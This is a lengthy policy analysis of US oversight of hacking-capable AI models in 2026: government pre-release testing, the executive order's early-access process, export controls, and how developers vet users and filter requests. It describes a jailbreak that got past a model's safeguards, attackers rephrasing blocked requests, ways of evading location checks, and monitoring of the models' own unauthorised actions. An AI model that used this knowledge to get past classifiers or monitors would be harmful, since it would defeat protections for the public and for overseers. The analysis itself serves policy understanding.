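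Even a final version of AI 800-1 would be voluntary. Its advice could still become influential if an agency wrote it into a contract, or if a court used it to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

NIST issued a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 for a broader group of organisations. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, covering how to secure AI systems, use AI in defence and withstand attacks that use AI. A hospital could use it to plan its defences, but the profile would not help a developer decide whether the hospital should have access to a restricted model.

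The practices that NIST published with CISA and the NSA in October deal with AI agents that break their operators' rules. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they apply to "uninstructed" actions, and that an agent obeying a hostile user counts as instructed. The main definition would therefore cover a model that hacked a bank by itself during a test, but not a customer who used a model to hack one. AI 800-1 is more relevant to misuse by customers.

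### When a test becomes a condition of release

A CAISI test can affect a release without any legal requirement. If testers find a way around a safeguard, the developer has reason to fix the safeguard before launch, and CAISI lists voluntary product improvements among the aims of its agreements. But the developer can ignore the finding. The test becomes a condition of release in practice when the developer expects another agency to block or delay the model after a bad result.

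Executive Order 14409 made this more likely, even though it created no licence. The order gives NIST only a consulting role in the classified benchmark, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected CAISI to play a meaningful part in the reviews because of its expertise. The firm also questioned whether the government might use early access to win concessions from developers or impose "soft mandates". In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* confirmed that CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

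It's hard to tell how much a CAISI result counts under that unpublished framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give key documents to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June offers some evidence of how a test can support a binding decision. After the government imposed export controls on 12 June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 the same day.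 Anthropic built the classifier in response to the report that led to the controls, so CAISI presumably tested it while they were in force.

Anthropic has stated first-hand that CAISI tested the revised safeguards, but the company wanted the controls lifted. CAISI does not appear to have published its own account. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also places the review before the end of the controls, but it draws on Anthropic's post and adds little independent support. Anthropic's own figure is that the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, and its post does not give the number of other techniques CAISI tried.

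The post also doesn't establish that Commerce made a good test result a condition of lifting the controls. That would make sense, because CAISI and the export-control office are both in the Commerce Department, and officials would want some evidence that the problem was fixed. If it did, CAISI's test mattered because Commerce could keep the controls in place. Without an order in force, Anthropic could have released the model whatever CAISI thought of the safeguards.

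Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. NIST seems well placed to do this work, since it already writes security standards and CAISI has tested the safeguards in question. A published scale would help developers predict whether a jailbreak might lead to an order. If NIST leaves the job to the companies, the firms under review will have the most influence over what counts as serious.

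### Whether CAISI or the NSA should lead

One argument for CAISI is that it has tested dozens of models and its staff already work with the main developers. OpenAI has urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power. Because CAISI is a civilian agency, it could also publish its methods, as it did for GLM-5.2, so outside researchers could look for mistakes.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects to giving the NSA the final decision on which models count as covered. The benchmark is classified, and the order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress. A smaller developer or an academic couldn't check whether the NSA applied its threshold consistently. Hickok also points out that an intelligence agency would help choose which organisations get early access to the most capable models. This is a more serious concern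 with the NSA than it would be with CAISI, because the NSA has an interest in finding flaws to exploit.

The NSA's advantage is its knowledge of real attacks. It can compare a model with hacking methods that the public has never seen, and its staff have the clearances to discuss them. A public test like ExploitBench can show that a model is good at exploiting known flaws in Chrome, but not whether it would help a foreign intelligence service that already has better tools. Hickok accepts one reason for secrecy, that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect.

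This is a good argument for keeping some test material secret, but a weaker one for giving the NSA control of the whole process. CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing and bring in experts from other agencies. CAISI could run the main evaluation and publish its general method, and the NSA could add classified tasks and report on them to Congress in private. The two agencies would still need a rule for what happens when they disagree.

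Either agency might struggle with the amount of testing. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns that government evaluators may not keep up with new models, and proposes giving qualified outside evaluators access as well. He adds that some outside testers have already had too little time to reach firm conclusions. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic has promised staff and computing power to support government testing, which would help but would also make the testers partly dependent on a company they evaluate.

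The case for CAISI's independence has weakened since the order. In April, the White House forced out a new director within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now the centre's acting director. In October, CNA relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

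Some people think this could bring CAISI more money and influence. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. The order also gives Cairncross a say in which models the NSA designates. If CAISI's senior officials answer to him, moving the lead from the NSA to CAISI would therefore provide less of an independent check than supporters of the move want.

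## How does the 2026 executive order give the government early access to new models?

Executive Order 14409 invites AI developers to show the government their strongest hacking models before anyone else outside the company can use them. Developers can decline, and the order sets no penalty for doing so. But the government's influence over releases goes beyond the text of the order. Within a month of the signing, OpenAI had held back a model at the government's request, while agencies were still designing the process the order called for.

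### The process in section 3

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the process, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST. For a developer that takes part at every stage, the text in the Federal Register implies roughly this sequence:

1. While the model is still under development, the developer asks the government whether it is a covered frontier model.
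2. The government measures the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark and compares the result with a threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, the organisations that will get the model next.
5. The developer releases the model more widely. The order sets no date for this.

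The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the director of CISA. The sentence that grants this power doesn't mention judging each model against the threshold. But because the threshold is secret, setting it gives the NSA director most of the power over which models cross it. A developer might not learn how close its model came, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

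The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process.

The 30 days in the order come before release to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and the government uses the whole period, partners could get the model on 31 March, and the public might get it that same week or several months later.

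The order doesn't specify whether "access" means using the developer's API or holding a copy of the weights. If the government holds a copy, a spy could steal the weights from the government as well as from the developer. The order calls for protections against leaks, insiders and misuse of the developer's intellectual property.

The order also doesn't cover what happens if the testers find something alarming on the 29th day. Section 3 gives the government no power to extend the review or block the release. Under its last clause, 3(c), nothing in the section authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

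That clause protects developers less than it seems to. It applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. So the Commerce Department did not breach the letter of the order when it used export controls against two Anthropic models ten days after the signing. Section 5 also provides that nobody has a right to enforce the order in court. If a 30-day review took 60 days, the developer could stop cooperating but couldn't sue under the order.

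An analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not have created a licensing system this way, because the order cites no statute that would allow one and the courts would quickly block a system without statutory authority. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* agrees that section 3(c) rules out an "FDA for AI", but says the benchmark provides a basis for a workable mandatory system. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, also says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. If Congress made review compulsory, the agencies would already have a test and a threshold.

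### From 90 days to 30

Tom's Hardware reports that a May draft of the order set a 90-day review period, much longer than the final one, and that an earlier, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. By May the administration was calling the review voluntary, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Trump had planned to sign the May draft on the 21st but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He reportedly changed course after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* mentions concerns that the draft could make American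 AI less competitive.

These reasons for dropping the draft don't explain why the administration chose 30 days rather than 45 or 60. Thirty days is plenty of time to run existing automated tests such as AISI's cyber ranges. It could be too short if a model is too capable for those tests, or if the developer has to repair a safeguard and resubmit the model.

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the government's own use of frontier models. The agencies that review a model may therefore also want to be its customers. The memorandum also directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and technology, according to the Congressional Research Service.

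Government agencies can still lose access to a model. In June, parts of the NSA, which is responsible for judging the most capable models, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

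### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview. About 20 customers could use its strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not name them, but Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that the administration had approved them all.

OpenAI described the government's role more mildly. Its announcement said that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it had sent a list. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks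 early access*, Altman calls extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but objects to "the government picking the customers". His objection suggests that the government did more than receive a list.

The government's request changed Sol's release, although OpenAI also had some safety reasons of its own for releasing the model gradually. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Altman said that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch" that day. OpenAI judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But it was less sure what Sol could do in combination with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for the phased release.

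The company accepted the limits as a short-term step while it helped the administration develop a "repeatable process" for later models. It said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it would keep the model from developers, businesses, security professionals and international partners who could benefit from it. The White House replied that it was still working with AI companies on the challenges of scaling the technology.

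On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. The report is hard to reconcile with the White House official's later denial to CNBC, unless the official meant only formal, legal approval.

The episode did not follow the order's sequence. The framework didn't exist yet, the agencies had until 1 August to set the threshold, and nobody has announced that the NSA designated GPT-5.6 as a covered model. In June the government influenced both the choice of early partners and the timing of the public release, but Section 3 describes a government role only in choosing the partners.

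### The August framework

The White House finished the framework on time and did not publish it. On 3 August an official said it was final and companies would meet officials the next day to discuss it, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Four days later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process were still confidential.

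The arguments for classifying the benchmark don't justify withholding an unclassified description of the procedure. A hospital network that wanted to become a trusted partner would need to know how to apply, and a new developer would need to know whom to contact and what the government might do with its model.

CBS News found the text still unpublished on 10 September, as did Conner on 13 October. The White House does not appear to have released it since. Conner says outsiders can't answer some basic questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

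The government hasn't published a list of participants. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported on 27 August that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The agency wants access to "all" models, but the order invites developers to share only the covered ones. Wider access makes some practical sense, because the agency can't tell whether a model is above the threshold without testing it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the most likely participants because they read the draft, but that did not commit them to joining.

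It is also unclear whether any particular model has been through the process. OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). One would expect a phased rollout after a federal review, but OpenAI's own August warning about Astra's hacking ability was reason enough to go slowly. Neither the company nor the government appears to have confirmed that Astra, or any later model, went through the framework.

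There is better evidence that the government and AI companies talk to each other. According to The Paypers, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA said in their joint statement of 2 December on cryptography that they had worked with AI companies to assess the companies' discoveries. But a company could report a discovery without letting the government use the model that made it.

### How voluntary is it?

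Several critics had called the process compulsory in practice well before the framework was final. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its evidence was that the administration had removed public access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. Conner wrote both that article and the October one, so the two shouldn't count as independent support. The foundation leans right and the centre leans left, so the complaint is not simply partisan.

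Other critics are more concerned about the lack of rules. Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreigners using Fable 5 chaotic and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions against individual companies that leave the whole industry uncertain. Developers can plan for a strict rule much more easily than for interventions they can't predict.

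Still, OpenAI's compliance doesn't prove that the government coerced it. The company may have had other reasons to comply, since it sells to the government, wanted to shape the framework, and had some doubts about the model. It also criticised the arrangement in public and still launched the model broadly. The clearest test would be a developer refusing a request, but none is known to have done so.

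In a second case, in late September, the White House asked developers to stop giving their models to Britain's AISI before release. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report that draws on Politico and the Telegraph, the administration reasoned that the United States should test the models first because the developers are American. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House dropped the request after Britain's AI minister lobbied against it. On 11 October, the Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed the news.

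If these reports are right, one of the world's most experienced testers paused its work because of an informal request and resumed a few weeks later after an informal decision. The executive order had no visible role in the request or the decision.

The order is therefore legally voluntary, but calling it "voluntary" is misleading about a developer's position, because a company that receives a request can't look up what the government is entitled to ask for.

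### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next agreement with the industry contained even less about access. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight, all within the company or paid for by it: technical controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. Companies are supposed to make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord does not appoint a government auditor, and none of the four layers involves showing a model to the government or vetting the company's customers.

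The accord doesn't bind the companies to much, either. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards.

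Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promises. Firmer promises in the accord would make that easier. Cato's main criticism, which applies directly to access, is that the accord leaves companies unsure when the government can intervene, on what grounds, and with what tools. The events of June had raised the same questions.

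Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force. The Business Times reports that the Force said on 9 October that developers "must" report security incidents involving their models, but the newspaper doesn't identify a law requiring this. A week later, however, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for AI incidents, and the National Law Review lists reporting as one of their five stages. The Force does not appear to have claimed any power over who may use a model, though it could become the office that makes requests about access.

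### Models that the process would miss

The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary process misses any developer that doesn't take part. It adds that the agencies might define covered models too narrowly and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing funding and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking would need.

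A developer has some reasons not to take part. Officials may ask probing questions about how it built the model, what data it used and what its own testers found. The government would then hold sensitive details about several companies' models in one place, which would make its systems a more attractive target for spies.

The gap may be fairly small for American models that people use through an API, because so few companies are at the frontier. The Center for American Progress counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, so the process could cover most of the American frontier if those three take part. The administration is more or less relying on such cooperation. In the order's opening section, it promises to work with industry and rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

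The gap is wider for open-weight models, where a review before release matters most. A Chinese developer like Moonshot has little reason to give the NSA a month of early access to its next model. The order also wouldn't stop an American developer from publishing weights without telling the government.

### Choosing the trusted partners

Early access to these models is valuable because a bank that gets one several weeks before its competitors can find and fix flaws in its software while theirs is still exposed. The government helps choose the partners, so it could reward its friends with early access and withhold it from its critics.

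The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned before the signing that an administration able to hold up a developer's revenue could extract concessions. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute thought the trusted-partner clause could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that such conflicts occur. After the GPT-5.6 preview, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company", with no law, process or oversight.

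The Center for American Progress describes how the power could be misused. The administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

These cases are hypothetical, and nobody has published evidence that the administration excluded a partner for political reasons. The White House has responded that companies decide on their own releases and that it works with them. But outsiders can't check whether the administration chose partners fairly, because its criteria are not public and neither OpenAI nor the government named the roughly 20 customers at the launch. The administration could answer much of the criticism by publishing the criteria and, where security allows, the names.

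Congress may force the administration to disclose more about the framework. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information. Lau and colleagues report in their November roundup that incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. Once Democrats take control of the committees in January, they will be able to subpoena the framework and the list of GPT-5.6's first customers.

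## How can a developer limit who uses a hacking-capable model?

If the government bars someone from using a model, the developer has to distinguish that person from its other users. Anthropic and OpenAI built fairly elaborate systems for this in 2026. The companies check applicants' identities, filter requests, keep records of use, and put limits in their contracts with customers and resellers. These systems are reasonably good at confirming that a customer is a real security company, but much worse at establishing a user's nationality, which the June order against Anthropic required.

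### Identity and organisation checks

A developer learns little more from a basic API account than that the user has an email address and can pay. Anthropic asks for more identification from users who want its models with fewer blocks on security work. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, while an individual shows a physical photo ID, such as a passport or driver's licence, and may have to take a live selfie.

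Genuine documents confirm that a company exists or that an applicant looks like the person on the ID card, but not what either will do with the model. Criminals can register companies too, so Anthropic requires harder-to-fake evidence from firms paid to simulate attacks. A small firm needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A better-known firm can rely on an industry accreditation or on public credit for finding a security flaw. A criminal group could still meet these requirements, but it would have to plan a year ahead or buy a company that already met them.

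An identity check also confirms who the user is only at the time of the check. The user might later lend the account to a friend or lose it to a thief. Developers try to reduce this risk with stronger logins. OpenAI announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that individuals in its defender programme would need hardware security keys, small devices required to sign in. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys, even in its lowest tier. An API key works like a password for software, so anyone who copies one can use it.

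Organisations in Anthropic's higher tiers must attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. An attestation gives Anthropic grounds to remove a company that lied, but doesn't prove that the checks took place. Limits on the number of users are easier to enforce. Red Team Access, the middle tier, allows up to 75 users, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra people.

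### Location and nationality

Every internet request arrives with an IP address, a number that identifies a network connection. A developer can look up the address in a database to estimate which country the connection is in, but the address doesn't show the user's citizenship. An Indian engineer in Chicago will usually share an IP address with American colleagues in the same office, and an American on holiday in Lisbon appears to be in Portugal. Someone in Moscow can appear to be in Ohio by using a VPN, a service that relays traffic through a computer in another location.

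The final user is even harder to identify when a company builds its own product on an API. Suppose a German company runs a code-checking service on a server in Virginia, and a customer in Brazil uploads a program. The server passes the code to the model's developer, which sees the German company's account and an address in Virginia but may see no sign of the customer.

The June order covered more than direct logins to Claude. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they might also have to control API calls, internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a restricted model. A foreign employee could use the model through a sales platform without knowing which model was behind it.

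Identity documents are better evidence of nationality than an address, but Anthropic's existing check wasn't designed to establish it. The check accepts a driver's licence, which a foreign resident can hold. A passport shows a nationality, though the holder may have a second one. To enforce a nationality rule properly, Anthropic would have needed suitable documents from every direct user and some assurance from every business customer about the people using its products. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic had no way of checking its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

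Location checks still have some use. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists account creation from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban. This rule probably stops people who don't hide where they are. IP address checks work better when the developer already knows the customer. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released in November, OpenAI checks that API requests come from IP addresses it has approved for the customer. Someone who stole the customer's API key would also have to send requests through the customer's network.

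### Classifiers and the problem of rare attackers

A classifier can act before any harm is done and works without identifying the user. It can often detect a request for a working exploit, but it can't determine whether the person asking has permission to attack the target.

The rarity of attackers also creates a statistical difficulty. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, users send 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones. The table shows what happens if it wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate requests, and if the developer cuts that rate to 0.1%.

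| Illustrative example | 1% wrongly blocked | 0.1% wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped | 950 | 950 |
| Malicious requests missed | 50 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 9% | about 49% |

If p is the share of requests that are malicious, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and w the rate of wrongful blocks, then

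share of blocks that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)w).

When one request in 1,000 is malicious (p = 0.001), catching every malicious request would barely change the share of blocks that are correct. Out of a million requests, the classifier would block 1,000 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 9% of its blocks would be correct. For 90% of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only about one in 9,500 legitimate requests.

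Wrongful blocks are more disruptive when an agent does the work, because one job can involve many requests. If each request has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a job of 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one interruption. At 0.1% per request, the chance is about 10%.

An attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the attacker would need 20 attempts on average. Real attempts aren't independent, because a jailbreak that works once may well work again. But 19 blocked requests from the same account are a strong warning if the developer checks the account's history as well as single requests.

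Anthropic lets its safeguards block many harmless requests. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls the safeguards on its public models conservative and says they block most cyber work. They are meant to allow ordinary code review and patching. ITPro reports that Anthropic's new classifier in June fixed the jailbreak that led to the government's order but also flagged more harmless requests.

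### Why developers also vet users

Vetting lets a developer relax the filter for the people it obstructs most. Suppose, in the same example, that vetted defenders send half of the legitimate requests and the developer stops filtering those requests. With the 1% classifier, wrongful blocks fall from 9,990 to 4,995. The classifier still stops 950 malicious requests, as long as no attacker has passed the vetting. The developer can also make the filter stricter for everyone else, because a defender who is repeatedly blocked can apply for access.

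Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 5.5 gives some idea of how much the filter changes with access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results of five attempts at each of ten simulated multistage cyber operations. With the public safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the lowest vetted tier, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The tasks were attacks from start to finish, so these figures don't measure how often the public version interrupts everyday defensive work.

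A mistake in vetting is more serious than a classifier's failure to block one request, which gives an attacker only one answer. An attacker who passes the vetting for Red Team Access gets a model that may carry out a whole intrusion without being blocked. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring the users they have approved.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's programme with the "know your customer" checks that banks must make before they open an account. The comparison works well for checking identity but less well for monitoring what the customer does next. A bank can see the amount and destination of a payment, whereas an AI developer may see only some code and a claim that the user is allowed to test it.

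### What monitoring can add

Monitoring can reveal patterns that aren't visible in a single request. One request to adapt an exploit might look like routine testing, but a week of records might show the same account trying that exploit on forty unrelated companies. A testing firm with forty clients would produce similar records, however. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. If customers supply the description of their own authorisation, they can lie about it.

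Monitoring often happens after the fact, when the user may already have the exploit. It also depends on keeping data, which some customers resist. A security firm's requests may contain a client's unpatched flaws, which the firm might reasonably not want anyone else to store. Anthropic requires data retention in its programme by default, but waives the requirement for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It is also preparing a system that would let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Customers approved for OpenAI's defender programme must arrange any exemption from retention separately.

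### Cloud resellers and products built on a model

Many customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the developer depends on those companies for some of its controls. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon service for running AI models, did not yet support human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic requires that review by default, so most Bedrock customers couldn't use the programme there.

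A company connects a cloud account to its approval by running a command in the account to show that it has administrator rights. Anthropic then knows who administers the account, but it may still not know who uses the software running there, even if the law requires the cloud provider to identify its own customers.

Contracts cover part of what the technical checks miss. An organisation in Anthropic's programme may use the models only on its own systems unless it gets separate approval to serve customers. If it runs a managed service, its own staff operate the model, and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI bans reselling its reduced-safeguard access or building it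 into a product for outsiders, and directs companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme.

These rules would exclude the Brazilian customer if the German code-checking company followed them. If the company broke them, the developer might mistake its traffic for that of a busy internal security team. The developer can cut off a customer for breaking its contract only after discovering the breach.

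### Project Glasswing, Mythos and Fable

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a short list of partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among those that received it at the launch in April. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the roughly 150 organisations that the company added on 2 June, which came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic chose them because of the damage an attack on their code could do. For most partners, it estimated that an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

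A list like this gives the developer a lot of control, because the developer can vet every member, but it leaves out nearly everyone who might need the model. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Because the programme had foreign members, any American rule based on nationality could also disrupt it.

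On 2 June, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capability. Within ten days, it had released a model with that capability to the public, Claude Fable 5, with new safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers that block dangerous cyber work. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of those protections removed, and Anthropic released it to a limited group.

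This pairing gives ordinary users the model's general abilities while reserving its hacking skill for people Anthropic has vetted. But someone who gets past Fable's safeguards may reach abilities that Anthropic meant to keep in Mythos. A flaw in the public version can therefore become a reason to restrict both versions, as happened in June.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. All three tiers now include Mythos. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply for the lowest tier. Anthropic had limited Mythos to a short list of organisations six months earlier. Now an individual researcher with a paid account and a photo ID can apply for a newer version, although many of its cyber safeguards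 stay on.

### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme started from its public models. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In its example, a user asks for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw. The default GPT-5.5 refuses or flags the request. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the exploit and a small test server to run it on, but declines to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, runs the live test. At that level, OpenAI relies heavily on its vetting and on the user's honesty about who owns the website.

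In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers of its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue removed the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own refusal training in place. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often. In OpenAI's tests, the public version of Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. Sol with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

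Removing the filters made almost no difference for the most dangerous requests, because the model still refused them. Blue was meant for work like malware analysis and incident response, which this test didn't cover. The figures also come from OpenAI's own set of requests, and outsiders can't check how well those requests represent what security teams do.

### The limits on Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the first of its models to reach that level. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that could take over a computer when a hardened browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI was worried that the answers had been in the training data, so it assembled 20 newer flaws.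 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on those too, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI released Astra to the public but held back its most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get them. OpenAI planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue afterwards. It has done so only in part, because Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation is also approved for Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, so independent researchers, with rare exceptions, get the same Astra as the general public. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, even Blue users in a Red-approved organisation need Red themselves.

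Astra refuses a wider range of security requests from members of the public whose accounts OpenAI judges to be higher risk, and OpenAI monitors more of their activity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also monitors all of Astra's external use of tools for unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running jobs with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running over the API stops.

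OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of Astra for security research on 5 November. This version is also rated Critical, and even organisations with Red access need separate approval to use it.

### How the two programmes compare

| Tier | Who can qualify | What it unlocks | Records and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Data retained unless exempt |
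| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised intrusion tests, exploit development | Data retained unless exempt; company-controlled devices |
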